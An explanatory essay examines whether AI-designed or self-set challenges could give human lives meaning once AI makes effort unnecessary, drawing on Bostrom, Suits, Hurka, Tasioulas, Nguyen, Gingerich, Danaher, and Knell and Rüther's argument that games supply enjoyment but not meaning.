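# Can designed challenges give life meaning once AI makes human effort unnecessary?

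## What the question assumes and the terms it needs

The post-instrumental condition is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's name for a world in which nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. In *Deep Utopia*, Bostrom (2024) supposes that people develop superintelligent AI safely and use it well, and that machines then do every useful task better than people could. One proposal is that people in such a world should live by designed challenges, meaning goals with obstacles that someone sets up for the sake of the striving and not because anyone needs the result. Chess problems and marathons are examples. The player may set the challenge, or another person may, or an AI, in which case the player would be living by what Bostrom calls artificial purpose.

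The supposition sets aside the dangers that people lose control of AI and that a few owners keep the proceeds. In *In Defence of the Post-Work Future*, the philosopher Danaher (2019) argues for a life of games, but says his argument holds only if everyone shares fairly in the automated abundance. Someone who doubts that this will happen can still use the scenario to test what they value. Bostrom likens it to a particle accelerator because its extreme conditions bring out what our values consist of.

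AI in late 2026 was still some way from making human effort unnecessary, though closer than most people had expected a few years before. AI systems could do research-level mathematics, and they wrote much of the software at the companies that build them. But they still fell short of human professionals on many paid projects, and most people who wanted a job still had one.

### Shallow and deep redundancy

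Bostrom thinks that people could become redundant to two very different degrees. Hammerton (2024) explains in his review of *Deep Utopia* that under shallow redundancy, machines do virtually all the paid work. A translator whom nobody will hire any more has lost her wage and her profession, but she still has practical reasons to do things. If she wants to be fit, she has to exercise, and if she wants to read Persian, she has to study it. Bostrom considers her problem relatively superficial. His remedy is a culture that educates people for leisure, and he points to historical precedents.

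Deep redundancy removes the practical reasons as well. Bostrom imagines nanobots that condition the body during sleep and AI-directed brain editing that gives someone a new language or skill without study. The translator could then get every benefit of a run by staying in bed, except the run itself. Even parents' effort might become unnecessary. The Economist's *If AI advances mean machines can do the work* mentions parenting as a task that AI could do better in Bostrom's more radical scenario.

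Most of the usual advice to people without jobs applies only to the shallow case. Growing vegetables, getting fit and helping out at a shelter still have a point after someone loses a job, but they would not under deep redundancy. Automation is also unlikely to stop at the shallow case. Danaher calls it naive to expect machines to take over only the work people dislike. He argues that any technology capable of ending paid work would also extend to scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which are among the things people find most meaningful. That would leave activity that people take up for its own sake. Decades earlier, and without considering AI, the philosopher Bernard Suits had worked out the structure of one large class of such activity.

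### What a game is

Suits (1973), in *The Elements of Sport*, defines game-playing by four elements, which golf illustrates. The first is a goal that one can describe without mentioning the game, such as the ball being in the hole. Suits calls this the pre-lusory goal, from the Latin *ludus*, a game. The second is the permitted means of reaching the goal, which in golf are strokes with a club. The third is the constitutive rules, which forbid more efficient means such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. The fourth is the lusory attitude, which is the player's acceptance of those rules just because they make the activity possible. His short version, which he admits is only approximately accurate, is that playing a game is "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles".

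In *What Is a Game?*, Suits (1967) raised the objection to his own golf example that a golfer wants to get the balls into the holes in as few strokes as possible, and pursues that goal as efficiently as she can. Playing inefficiently does not make golf any more of a game. The 1973 definition addresses the objection by separating the pre-lusory goal from the goal of winning, which exists only within the rules, so a cheat can get the ball into the hole but cannot win.

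For designed challenges, the lusory attitude matters most. Suits illustrates it with two travelers, Smith and Jones, who are going from A to C under a rule that forbids the short way through B. Smith wants to hear a concert at C and would like the rule revoked. Jones is in a race. He has no particular interest in being at C, and he wants the rule to stay because his aim is to get there without passing through B. Both men face the same obstacle, but only Jones is playing a game. By this test, a challenge set by an AI is a game for someone who accepts its rules for the sake of the activity, but a bureaucratic nuisance for someone who complies just because there is a rule.

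Why would anyone want unnecessary obstacles? Suits's answer is that games let people realize capacities for which ordinary life has little room or none. A good golf swing is useless in any other pursuit, and without golf nobody would have developed one. (He also imagined a utopia in which playing games is all that remains to do.)

Danaher adopts Suits's definition of a game and adds a condition he calls triviality, meaning that a game serves no higher purpose and the players know it. The condition applies only to outcomes. Danaher thinks the skill, friendships and frustration that players gain from a game are real. Players can also care enormously about something trivial. Suits gives the example of George, a golfer whose devotion to the sport has left his wife and six children destitute, and insists that George is still playing a game.

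Automation makes this class of activities larger. Nobody needs a carpenter to make a table by hand when a machine can do it more efficiently, so hand carpentry is already close to being a game. Danaher thinks only the pay keeps it from being one. By the same reasoning, exercise in a world with Bostrom's nanobots would be a game with a rule against nanobots.

### Needs, happiness and meaning

Whether such activities do people any good is partly a question for psychology. Much of the evidence comes from self-determination theory, according to which people do well when three basic needs are met: competence, autonomy and relatedness (Rigby and Ryan, 2016, *Time Well-Spent?*). Competence is the need to feel effective and to grow, which people satisfy by succeeding at a challenge, learning something new or feeling mastery. Autonomy is the need to act willingly, which people satisfy by pursuing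 what they personally endorse. People can have autonomy without acting alone, as a runner does when she gladly follows her coach's plan. Relatedness is the need to feel connected to other people, and respected and valued by them.

Circumstances can also actively thwart a need. Psychologists call this need frustration and measure it separately from a lack of satisfaction. Rigby and Ryan connect it with emotional distress and psychopathology. A game that frustrates its players' needs can leave them in a worse mood, or even angry.

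Satisfying these needs, being happy and having meaning in life are distinct, and a life could have the first two without the third. Happiness, which psychologists call subjective well-being, is how good a person's life feels to them. Meaning in life is what makes a life significant or worthwhile, and on many philosophical accounts a person can be mistaken about whether their life has it. The three tend to go together. Rigby and Ryan argue that people who pursue worthwhile goals usually satisfy their needs along the way, and that this raises their well-being and gives them a sense of meaning.

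But a person can also have one without the other. Someone who spends a winter nursing a dying friend may be unhappy for most of it and later count those months among the most meaningful of her life. An expert at a solitary puzzle game may be highly competent and in excellent spirits, yet get no relatedness from the game, and it is far from obvious that her thousandth puzzle adds anything to the significance of her life. Bostrom's optimism depends partly on this distinction. Hammerton reports his argument that even if lives in a deep utopia fell short on meaning, they could have enough pleasure and beauty to make up for it.

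Players seem to make a similar distinction. Rigby and Ryan describe 2015 research by Mary Beth Oliver and colleagues on how people perceive fun games and meaningful games. Satisfying the needs for autonomy and competence accounted for enjoyment in all the games, however meaningful players found them. The games that players rated as their most meaningful relied more on story and were associated with satisfying two other needs, relatedness and insight. So an AI that matched a challenge perfectly to a player's skill might make it very enjoyable but add little meaning. However, these ratings only show what players find meaningful, which would not be enough for a philosopher who thinks that meaning depends on what a life contributes to the world.

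### The achievement gap

Psychologists measure competence as an experience, whereas an achievement is something a person has actually done. Danaher and the philosopher Sven Nyholm use the term "achievement gap" for the loss of chances to achieve something valuable when machines take over the work. Suppose an AI designs a drug, robots test it, and a chemist signs the final report. The chemist has played a part in a cure, but it would be odd to call the cure her achievement. A basic income could replace her salary, but it wouldn't restore her lost chance to achieve something valuable.

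This report takes its account of achievement from the philosopher Gwen Bradford. Writers on automation commonly state Danaher's version of her account as three conditions: the result is valuable, the person has made a real effort, and she has acted voluntarily. The chemist has trouble mainly with the effort condition, because the machines did the difficult part. In other jobs the problem is value, because automation leaves people with tasks whose results matter less. Automation threatens voluntary action less and might even increase it, because people who do not need a wage are freer to choose what they attempt.

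Bradford herself denies that an achievement has to produce something valuable. In *Featured Philosop-her* (2016), she describes an achievement as a difficult and competent process that culminates in a product. Edmund Hillary and Tenzin Norgay achieved something great on Everest, although being on top of a mountain has no value in itself. Had they gone up by helicopter, they would have reached the same spot and achieved hardly anything. Difficulty is relative to the person, so tying one's shoelaces can be an achievement for a man with one arm. Danaher's earlier summary of her work, *The Intrinsic Value of Achievements* (2017), on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions, has no value condition either. It lists a process that leads to a product, difficulty, and competent causation, which excludes winning the lottery. The requirement of a valuable result came later, and Danaher and Nyholm do not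 apply it strictly. They count neutral results, but hold that a more valuable result makes an achievement greater, other things being equal.

If an achievement must have a valuable result, then games, which are trivial in Danaher's sense, cannot close the gap. If Bradford is right that it need not, the gap affects useful work but not climbing Everest. John Tasioulas, a professor of ethics at Oxford, appears to hold the stricter view, since Big Think's *Why AI could transform all jobs into BS* explains achievement as meeting difficult challenges "for a worthwhile end". Bradford's definition fits ordinary speech better, since people call a marathon an achievement without asking what it was good for. But a life of marathons is not necessarily meaningful, because the definition does not establish how much such achievements contribute to meaning.

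### Where the answer turns

The easiest point to study is whether play meets the needs for competence, autonomy and relatedness while it lasts. Even if it does, today's players also have jobs, schools and families, so a good afternoon of play is weak evidence about a life made up of such afternoons. The benefit would have to carry over to that life and withstand the knowledge that machines do the same things better. Climbers still climb even though they know a helicopter could take them up, but a person who trains for years at something an AI does without effort may find it harder to keep caring about it.

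Who sets the goal may also matter. The lusory attitude and the need for autonomy both require the player to take on a challenge willingly, and it is unclear how far she can do so when an AI has picked it for her. A company that designs challenges and earns money from time played also has a reason to make them hard to leave, whether or not staying benefits the players.

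## The case that games could be enough

Suits described his utopia in *The Grasshopper* (1978), a philosophical dialogue. Its hero is the insect from Aesop's fable, who plays all summer while the ant works and dies in the winter because he has stored no food. Unlike Aesop, Suits blames the winter rather than the grasshopper. He argues that in a world where nobody had to store food, playing games would be the best thing a person could do.

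### Striver and Seeker

Suits begins by imagining a world where no one needs to work, because machines that people control by telepathy do it all. In a passage reproduced on the hobby site Face to Face Games, yachts and diamonds are as easy to pick as breadfruit in Tahiti. Danaher, on his blog Philosophical Disquisitions (2018), gives the example of a person who gets a house just by thinking about it. Mitchell's *Reconsidering The Grasshopper* describes the inhabitants as free of hardships and unrequited desires.

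Nobody in such a world has a reason to do one thing to get another, so people do only what they value for its own sake. This part of the argument is hard to fault, since it only describes what machines have made unnecessary.

Suits then has to show that the activities people value for themselves would turn out to be games. People could instead travel, talk and lie on beaches, but the Grasshopper expects them to tire of that. They could also contemplate, which Aristotle thought the best way to live. Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort report Suits's reply that people nearly always value contemplation partly because they think it improves them. That makes it a means to something else, unless they take it up as a game.

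The positive argument rests on two characters. One, John Striver, could have a house by wishing for it, but he builds it himself because carpentry takes skill and wishing takes none. He turns down the easy way for the sake of the activity, so he meets Suits's definition of a game-player and is playing in the same sense as a golfer, even if he calls himself a builder.

William Seeker is a scientist whose main goal in life is the pursuit of truth. But the computers in Utopia already hold every truth, and anyone can look it up. He can continue his pursuit only if he ignores the computers and runs experiments, collects data and reads papers. Lopez Frias and Gimeno Monfort explain that he has set himself unnecessary obstacles, and his science has become a game.

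Seeker's case is harder than Striver's because Striver ends up with a new house, while Seeker ends up with an answer that was already known. If Seeker loved the search itself, he still has it. But a scientist who wanted to tell people something they did not know would have lost a good deal.

The two characters make a life of games look much fuller than the phrase suggests, because building, research, farming and medicine could all continue as games alongside chess and golf. But they do not establish that games are all that remains. People in Utopia could presumably still spend an evening with an old friend, which is not a game because it has no goal with obstacles in the way. Suits himself wants work to be available to anyone in Utopia who would like some, and he says that game-playing is the essence of Utopia but "need not be the sole occupation" there.

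An activity is also not the best one just because it is the last one left. A castaway with only one book will read it every day, even if it is mediocre. To show that games are good, and not just all that people would have left, one has to explain what is good about them.

### What the Grasshopper is afraid of

Suits has the Grasshopper himself voice this worry. Early in the dialogue, the Grasshopper describes a recurring dream in which everyone is playing elaborate games while believing they are going about their ordinary lives. Whenever he convinces someone that they are playing a game, that person ceases to exist. Later, after coming back to life, he reinterprets the dream as a vision of Utopia.

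In a sequel to the dream, which Mitchell quotes, the Grasshopper foresees that some people in Utopia will come to feel that if their lives are merely games, "then those lives were scarcely worth living". They persuade themselves, and then others, that a house made by a person is worth more than one made by a computer, and finally they pass a law against using the computers. Eventually everyone believes again that carpentry and science are vitally necessary, and games go back to filling the time between serious tasks.

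The Grasshopper calls the belief about the houses a delusion, so he evidently thinks these people are wrong about houses. It is less clear that he thinks they are wrong about their lives. They have no shortages and can still play their games. They become unhappy because of what they now believe about the games, and the only cure they find is to stop believing it. Mitchell reads the episode as showing that the line between work and play is thin and movable, though he admits that he still finds parts of the chapter puzzling after a dozen readings.

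A story like this sets a demanding standard for anyone who thinks games could be enough, though it isn't evidence of how people would react. Defenders of that view need a reason for valuing a life of games that would still convince people who know they are living one.

### Hurka on difficulty

The philosopher Thomas Hurka has made the best-developed attempt to explain why games are worth playing. He and Tasioulas disagree about this in *Games and the Good*, a 2006 paper of which each wrote half. Hurka finds Suits's arguments that game-playing is the supreme good unpersuasive, and defends the weaker claim that it is one good among several. His two grounds are that good games are difficult and that people who play them for their own sake choose them because they are difficult.

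Hurka defends the view that difficulty is good in itself partly by appealing to what people already admire. Building up a successful business is a greater achievement than making a single sale, and the obvious explanation is that it is much harder. He also appeals to Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that stimulates the brain to give someone the experience of curing cancer or climbing Everest. Hurka thinks a person in the machine lacks a connection to reality, because her beliefs about her surroundings are false and she never reaches any of her goals. He counts two forms of this connection as good, knowledge, in which a person's mind fits the world, and achievement, in which she makes the world fit her mind.

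Hurka illustrates the value of achievement with arithmetic. Each goal a person achieves counts for one unit, plus one more for every other goal she achieved as a means to it. Seven unrelated goals are therefore worth seven units. The total is higher if the seven form a pyramid, in which four goals at the bottom serve two in the middle, and those two serve one at the top. The bottom goals are still worth one unit each, but the middle ones are worth three each and the top one is worth seven, for a total of seventeen. Hurka would add further value for precision, for variety, and for how much the person has to keep in mind at once. Golf does well by these standards, because a golfer has to drive the ball far and straight, get out of bunkers, putt, and plan all of this in advance.

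The sum is the same whatever the top goal is, whether a patient's recovery or a ball in a hole. But the player has to reach that goal for it to count. If bad luck stops her, her pyramid loses the goal's seven units and falls from seventeen to ten.

The arithmetic leaves out some kinds of difficulty. A weightlifter needs brute strength as well as good technique, and strength has no pyramid of goals beneath it. Hurka concedes that he cannot explain why people admire strength in weightlifting and boxing but not the physical feats of a pie-eating contest.

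The second ground of value comes from the player's attitude. Someone who plays golf purely for the prize money still plays golf by Suits's definition, since he accepts the rules in order to play. But in Utopia no prize money is worth having, so everyone is an amateur and accepts the rules because they make the game hard. Hurka argues that if something is good, loving it for what makes it good is a further good. Benevolence is good in this way because it is a love of other people's happiness. So a person who loves a hard game for its difficulty has something valuable that the pure professional lacks. Hurka's example is the baseball player Pete Rose, who was notorious for how badly he wanted to win. During a 1975 World Series game, Rose told an opposing coach that, win or lose, they were in the greatest game ever played. His team lost, and afterwards he said much the same to his manager.

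This value would presumably be more common in a post-instrumental world than it is now, because nobody would have any other reason to play.

More broadly, Hurka argues that an activity can aim at a goal even though all its value lies in the process. Aristotle held that when an activity aims at something beyond itself, its worth comes from that thing. On this view, a drive to Toronto is worth no more than being in Toronto, and the best activities, such as contemplation, aim at nothing further. Games fit neither description. A golfer has to aim at the hole to be playing at all, but getting the ball there adds nothing to the value of what she does. Hurka finds the same idea in Marx, who expected people to keep producing things after scarcity ended because they would want the work itself.

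If Hurka is right, people in Utopia who discover that they are only playing are still doing something worthwhile, though for a different reason than they had thought.

Hurka accepts that something would be missing, however. He thinks freeing a nation from oppression is better than winning a high-level chess tournament, even if the two are equally complex and difficult. Freeing a nation has better effects, but he thinks it is also better in itself, because succeeding at something good adds value to the activity. On this view, Garry Kasparov deserves less admiration than Nelson Mandela. People in Suits's utopia could follow every procedure that a doctor follows today, but if pressing a button cures the disease, they would not have the value that comes from actually curing someone. Hurka calls this an important good, and says that the utopia lacks it because the utopia is perfect.

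Hurka compares this concession with the philosopher G. E. Moore's remark that the best possible world could not contain compassion for real pain. Few people would want to keep the pain for the sake of the compassion, or keep smallpox so that doctors could go on treating it. Hurka thinks that a utopia with no useful work might still be better on balance than any world with some. But he does not rely on games alone. Writing for a general audience, Hurka (2019) lists pleasure, understanding and love as goods alongside achievement.

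### Three other accounts of what games are for

Hurka's critics mostly agree that games are valuable, but they disagree about why. Activities differ in how hard and how absorbing they are. Bingo is easy, counting grass is hard and dull, and a long rock climb at the edge of one's ability is hard and absorbing.

John Tasioulas, who wrote the other half of the 2006 paper, says in his abstract that play, not achievement, is first among the goods internal to games. *Games and the Good Life* (Ridge 2021) gives a detailed account of his argument. Tasioulas points out that many games are hardly about achievement at all, such as a pensioner's weekly bingo or a casual football game among factory workers at lunch. He suspects that philosophers who look for achievement everywhere are defending games in the spirit of the work ethic.

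Tasioulas's main counterexample is Joe, who counts the blades of grass in as many lawns as he can within a year and memorizes the totals. Joe counts by hand for twelve hours a day and fasts every other day. He gets little pleasure from it but feels fulfilled, and he is ten times as good at it as an amateur would be. Tasioulas thinks this has almost no value, however difficult it is. Difficulty becomes valuable only when the activity is already worthwhile in some other way, and play is typically what makes games worthwhile. If Joe enjoyed the counting, did it for a week a year in his free time and met other counters at an annual festival, his skill would start to look like a real achievement.

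Hurka has a better answer to the Joe example than this suggests. He allows that achievements built from subordinate goals of the same repetitive type may have no significant value, and counting grass is extremely repetitive. A more varied task would make a stronger objection. If Joe spent his year completing tax returns for an imaginary country with a long and intricate tax code, he might find it just as tedious. On Hurka's account this should be quite valuable, but most people would probably side with Tasioulas.

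Ridge also partly agrees with him that difficulty needs some other value to support it, but thinks that beauty, humor or physical fitness could do this as well as play. He observes that chess enthusiasts rarely say they play for the sake of achievement. They are more likely to say that chess is an engaging challenge, a reason that still holds if they lose. But he also mentions a man who grew fingernails to a combined length of more than nine meters. Many people admire such records for the perseverance behind them, even though nobody thinks the nails are worth having.

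Tasioulas's view creates a difficulty for a life made up entirely of games. As the philosopher Jonathan Gingerich summarizes it, play for Tasioulas is free, enjoyable activity that people set apart from ordinary life. The improved Joe plays for a week and then goes back to whatever he does the rest of the year, but in a post-instrumental world there may be no ordinary life to set play apart from. Suits's considered definition of play has a similar problem. Ridge notes that it defines playing as diverting resources from useful activity, which implies that nobody in Utopia can play, although everyone there plays games. Ridge finds this hard to believe, and a definition is a poor reason to think people would stop having fun. But the difficulty raises the question of whether play would still feel like play if people did nothing else.

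C. Thi Nguyen, a philosopher and rock climber, thinks the value of games lies in the player's experience of her own agency. Hurka (2021) describes Nguyen's view in *How Much Are Games Like Art?* in order to criticize it. In what Nguyen calls striving play, the player temporarily takes on a goal for the sake of the struggle, and loses interest in the goal when the game is over. The rewards of the struggle are largely aesthetic. A climber may enjoy the grace of a sequence of moves, the moment of seeing what to do next, or the fit between a climb and the limit of her abilities. In an abstract on a University of Kent page, Ridge and Nguyen add "stupid games". In these games, of which Twister would be an example, the fun lies in failing but comes only to players who really try to succeed.

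Hurka objects that a novice at her limit on an easy climb has as much of this fit as an expert at hers on a terrifying one. If so, it is unclear why the novice would bother to improve. He also doubts that players experience much of it. A basketball player taking the last shot of a playoff series is thinking about the rim and the defender's hand, and would probably miss if he stopped to appreciate his own agency. Someone in Nozick's experience machine could also have all these experiences without playing a real game.

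The last objection seems the strongest. The one about novices seems weaker when the question is whether games could be enough for everybody. Most people will never be experts at anything, so it is good news for them if a beginner can have the full value of a game. Nguyen does not deny that achievement matters, but in his reply, *Defending Games*, he argues that it cannot explain the variety of game-playing by itself, and that aesthetic value is at least as important.

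Gingerich (2018), in *Freedom and the Value of Games*, accepts Suits's definition and agrees that difficulty has value, but adds the experience of freedom as a separate source of value. When people start a game, they feel that they do not have to play it. Within the game, they may also feel that the outcome is open and depends on their own choices. A designer can encourage this by leaving the story open, providing several good strategies, or letting players decide what to aim for. His favorite example is *The Quiet Year*, in which players draw a map of a community after an apocalypse and tell its story. Most people would find it easier than chess, but Gingerich argues that it offers more freedom, since a chess player often sees only one right move, and that it is more valuable in that respect.

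The four accounts lead to rather different judgments of the three cases.

| Account | Bingo | Hard, varied and dull | Hard and absorbing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hurka: difficulty | Almost no value | Valuable | Very valuable, and more so for a player who loves the difficulty |
| Tasioulas: play | Valuable as play | Little or no value | Valuable as play, which also makes success an achievement |
| Nguyen: one's own agency | Little value, since the player decides nothing | Little value, unless the player enjoys being stretched | Very valuable |
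| Gingerich: freedom | Almost no value for an adult | Little value if each move has one right answer | Valuable to the extent that the player has real choices |

All four find value in hard, absorbing games, so an AI could design challenges of that kind, with plenty of room for choice, before philosophers resolve their disagreement. The disagreement matters more for people who don't enjoy hard things or are too ill for them. On Hurka's account, an old woman who spent her days in Utopia playing bingo would get almost none of the value that games can provide, though she might have plenty of pleasure and friendship, whereas on Tasioulas's account she would get the main value of games.

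The freedom that Gingerich describes might also weaken in Utopia. He argues that games are pleasurable partly because their consequences end when the game does, which is a relief to people whose other decisions could do real harm. People whose decisions never matter much would not need that relief. The openness inside a well-made game would survive, because it depends on the game's design.

### Danaher's utopia of games

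Danaher's version of the proposal requires less technology than Suits's. In his utopia of games, the stakes are trivial, the players know this, and no particular technology is necessary. The requirement that players know the stakes are trivial rules out a population that machines have tricked into believing its work is vital, which is roughly how the Grasshopper's Utopians end up. Because no particular technology is necessary, a choir or a chess club would qualify, and so would a fully simulated world, as long as the people inside knew it was simulated.

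Danaher concedes that people would lose the meaning they now find in scientific discovery and the relief of suffering, which is close to Hurka's concession about doctors and farmers. But he thinks their lives could still be good.

Trivial stakes may be a bigger problem than he allows, however. In his review of Nguyen, Hurka points out that playing well under pressure is one of the challenges people relish most in sport. A short putt to win the Open Championship is a different challenge from the same putt on the practice green. He thinks most people cannot feel much pressure unless something outside the game, such as money or a career, depends on the result. The golfer Lee Trevino defined pressure as playing for five dollars with two in your pocket, but in a world of abundance nobody would worry about losing five dollars. Reputation might still create pressure. A violinist can be sick with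 nerves before an amateur concert where only her standing among friends is at risk, and Danaher's conditions would hardly forbid stakes of that kind.

### Bostrom's five defenses

Suits makes games nearly the whole of a good life, while Bostrom gives them a much smaller role. In *Deep Utopia* he offers five defenses of life in a "solved world", where people have already overcome their practical problems: pleasure, the content of experience, activity for its own sake, artificial purpose, and purposes that come from other people and shared culture. Designed challenges belong to the fourth defense, artificial purpose. He discusses most of this in an interview with the podcaster Spencer Greenberg, Clearer Thinking's *The path to utopia* (2024).

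Bostrom starts by comparing people with insects. An insect's hard outer skeleton gives shape to its soft body, and he thinks practical necessities, such as having to pay the rent and brush their teeth, do the same for people. Without such demands, a person might turn into what he calls a contented pleasure blob.

Bostrom says that pleasure might turn out to be the most important single thing in utopia, and that people who look down on it might change their minds if they could sample what advanced technology would offer. He adds what he calls experience texture, which means that people would take their pleasure in something, such as understanding a truth or contemplating beauty. Neither pleasure nor experience texture requires people to do very much.

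The third defense adds activity that people do simply because they like it, such as dancing or wandering through a forest. They need not be trying to achieve anything, so there need be nothing to plan for or fail at. An artificial purpose gives them a result to aim at. If someone decides to cross the forest by nightfall without a map, it matters which way she turns, so she has to concentrate and she may fail. Bostrom's example is golf, where adopting an arbitrary goal makes the activity of pursuing it possible.

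Bostrom would stop the AI from doing the climb for her by building the restriction into the goal, as golfers do when they aim to sink the ball with a club. Even if superintelligent machines make every product of human effort unnecessary, no technology can achieve such a goal for her, because the goal includes her own effort. This applies Suits's theory of rules to a new setting, and it is the strongest technical point in favor of designed challenges.

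The restriction does not make the goal matter, though, since nobody needs the ball to go into eighteen holes. Bostrom grants that some people will find such purposes fake, and his last defense is meant for them. Suppose that Anna cares about Ben and wants him to have what he wants, and that Ben wants her to do a certain thing herself. Anna then has a real purpose that she did not invent and that no machine can fulfill for her. Bostrom admits that this case is "a bit hokey perhaps", but he thinks that subtler versions are common. For example, a tradition may survive only if people perform its rituals themselves instead of leaving them to robots. Greenberg offers the example of a wedding speech. The couple may be disappointed to learn that an AI wrote it, even if it was very good.

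These purposes are harder to abandon than a golfer's. A bored golfer can give up her goal by walking off the course, but Anna cannot cancel Ben's wish by losing interest in it, because the wish is his. That may be why such purposes feel less like games. Their weakness is that people could also create them deliberately, as Bostrom suggests, by adopting a wish in order to give a friend something to do. If Ben wants a hand-knitted sweater only because Anna needs a project, she might reasonably feel that he has set her a game without telling her.

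Bostrom adds that a solved world might reveal other reasons to act. He compares them to stars, which are there all day but visible only after sunset. While people have wars and diseases to deal with, they give little weight to honoring their ancestors or to the beauty of a life's shape. With the urgent problems gone, it would make sense to care about these more.

He says that he isn't trying to sell utopia in the book, and that living well in a solved world might mean giving up or rethinking some current values. He expects most of the remaining natural purposes to come from people's ties to one another, but those ties may not last. In the same interview he wonders whether a generation that grows up with AI companions might come to prefer them to human company. If that happened, fewer people would have a friend who wanted something from them in particular, and people would have to rely more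 on artificial purposes.

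## The case that games give enjoyment but not meaning

The philosophers Knell and Rüther accept that people could thrive in Danaher's utopia of games. They deny that this would make people's lives meaningful enough, because they treat meaning as a separate part of a good life from well-being. Their case runs as follows:

1. A life gains meaning from activity that produces something of objective value, which may be moral, intellectual or artistic.
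2. By Danaher's own description, the games in his utopia contribute nothing of great value in any of these areas.
3. The players know this, so they cannot rationally intend to contribute anything of great value by playing.
4. Games therefore cannot replace the meaning that people lose with their work, either through results or through intentions.

Knell and Rüther consider the players' intentions because some philosophers think meaning comes from what people try to do, whatever the result. On this view, a doctor who spends her life on a vaccine that never works may have lived as meaningfully as one whose vaccine succeeds, and an achievement gap would be no great loss. Knell and Rüther reply that an intention can give life meaning only if, as far as the person can tell, she has a realistic chance of carrying it out. Their example is Sisyphus, whom the Greek gods condemned to roll a rock up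 a mountain forever. The rock rolled back down every time, and after enough attempts he could no longer rationally intend to leave it at the top. Someone who sets out to cure patients when machines already cure everyone is in a similar position. Knell and Rüther call this loss a "striving gap". Scripter (2026) explains in *Is artificial intelligence a threat to meaningful work and living?* that it extends the worry about automation from the value of the result to the process of working toward it.

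The striving gap is a serious problem for Suits's scientist William Seeker if he hopes to discover something new, but much less of a problem for someone playing a game. A goalkeeper facing a penalty has a fair chance of saving it, so she can rationally try. She cannot rationally try to improve the world much by saving it, but hardly any goalkeeper tries to do that now.

The argument therefore depends mostly on the claim that meaning needs a valuable result. Danaher defends games by saying that players could still develop courage, generosity and a sense of fair play. Knell and Rüther answer that these traits contribute to well-being and not to meaning. That seems too quick, because they count moral goodness among the sources of meaning, and a chess player who lets a nervous beginner take back a blunder has done something kind, however trivial the game. They could say that such kindnesses are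 too small to matter much, but then the disagreement is about how much meaning games can give, which their argument does not settle.

### A Sisyphus who succeeds

Knell and Rüther also imagine a version of the myth in which the gods make the rock roll down a million times and then stay at the top on the next attempt. Sisyphus would then have an achievable goal and an enormous artificial obstacle, so they say his task would fit Danaher's definition of a game exactly. They doubt that this makes his labor meaningful, and they conclude that overcoming artificial obstacles does not confer meaning by itself.

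Most readers will share the doubt, but Sisyphus is not really playing a game in Suits's sense, since he has no easier method to reject and the gods are forcing him. Suppose instead that a crane could put the rock on the summit for good, but Sisyphus volunteers to push it up by hand a million and one times because he wants the challenge. He would then be playing a game, but his life still wouldn't seem very meaningful.

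Sisyphus's game is also extremely dull. At ten ascents a day, it would take him about 274 years, and every ascent would be the same. Even Hurka, who thinks difficulty is good in itself, gives little value to achievements this repetitive. We can test whether the dullness is why his life seems to lack meaning by changing the example. If the mountain had a thousand faces, so that each ascent needed a new route, and Sisyphus had companions who trusted him to hold the rope, his life would be a long career in mountaineering, and it would no longer be obvious that it lacked meaning. Anyone who says it still lacks meaning because nobody benefits from a rock on a summit is assuming that meaning requires a valuable result, so they can't use the example to support that premise.

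The changed myth counts against one defense of games, that having an achievable goal is enough to give life meaning. This Sisyphus can succeed, so his intention is rational, yet his life looks almost as bleak as before. An AI could supply endless achievable goals, but whether they gave life meaning would still depend a great deal on what the goals were like.

### Danaher on artificial worlds

Danaher's *Virtual Reality and the Meaning of Life*, a chapter that predates this criticism, sets out a theory of meaning that is more favorable to games. He uses "virtual reality" to cover both computer simulations and settings that people create by imagination and agreement, such as a stage or a sports field. On his theory, a life has meaning only if the person living it finds it fulfilling and makes some positive difference to the world. Like Knell and Rüther, he is interested in moral, intellectual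 and artistic value, but he counts a person's virtues and good relationships as morally good for the world, and he thinks that meaning comes in degrees.

Players can meet these conditions to some extent. They can make real friends in a simulated world and comfort someone who is having a bad time. They can treat a game as a craft with its own standards, and a skilled performance can be beautiful. Danaher compares players with great actors and sports stars, whose lives center on a fantasy or on arbitrary constraints. He thinks these people can obviously live meaningful lives.

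The comparison is persuasive against anyone who says that an artificial goal makes an activity meaningless. It does less to show that games would give meaning to ordinary players. A great footballer's career is meaningful partly because it gives pleasure to millions of people, and Danaher himself mentions that performances can uplift an audience. Knell and Rüther point out that if everyone took up art in their free time, there would be far more of it than anyone wanted to look at. Sport has the same problem, because if everyone were playing, nobody would be left to watch. Most players would have to rely on friendship, character and craft for meaning. Even craft may count for less, since Danaher values skills partly because people can use them to produce other things of value, and nobody in a post-instrumental world would need them for that.

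Danaher also considers a bolder argument, which he associates with the historian Yuval Noah Harari. People already live meaningful lives, and much of what they care about, including money, marriage and religion, depends on shared imagination, so they should be able to find meaning in a simulated world too. Danaher finds this somewhat compelling but warns against pushing it too far. Money and religion seem to be poor precedents for his utopia, because people take them seriously, while the players in his utopia have to know that the stakes are trivial. A woman who prays every morning doesn't regard prayer as a game, and she would probably lose something if she came to see it as one.

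The complaint that a virtual life isn't real usually rests on Nozick's experience machine, to which Hurka appealed. Danaher reports that researchers have tried other versions of the thought experiment, including some in which people decide whether to unplug from the life they already have. The answers are mixed, which suggests that some of the resistance to the machine is just attachment to the status quo. Games such as golf also differ from the machine in that players know they are playing, while the machine's users forget that they are in it.

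A more troubling objection draws on the philosopher Thomas Nagel, who argued that life is absurd because people can always step back from what they are doing and find it arbitrary. In a simulated world they could also change it. A player could restore a lost castle from a backup or rewrite a quest that is too hard. Danaher worries that this would make the absurdity more vivid, since people could revise everything in practice as well as in theory. He answers that they would still have physical bodies and moral obligations, which they cannot revise at will. That is reasonable for the near future, but in Bostrom's utopia technology can reshape bodies too, and obligations to other people might be the only thing left that people cannot revise.

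### Does meaning require producing something?

Knell and Rüther's first premise belongs to a wider debate about meaning in life. In *Toward a Theory of Great Meaning in Life*, Metz (2010) uses "the good, the true and the beautiful" as a rough name for three great sources of meaning: certain kinds of moral achievement, intellectual reflection and artistic creation.

Hammerton explains why this is awkward for Bostrom. On Metz's theory, as he presents it, a meaningful life must be oriented toward the good in a way that actually produces value. If machines have made all human effort redundant, people can no longer produce any value, so life in deep utopia would lack a crucial ingredient of meaning whether or not people played games.

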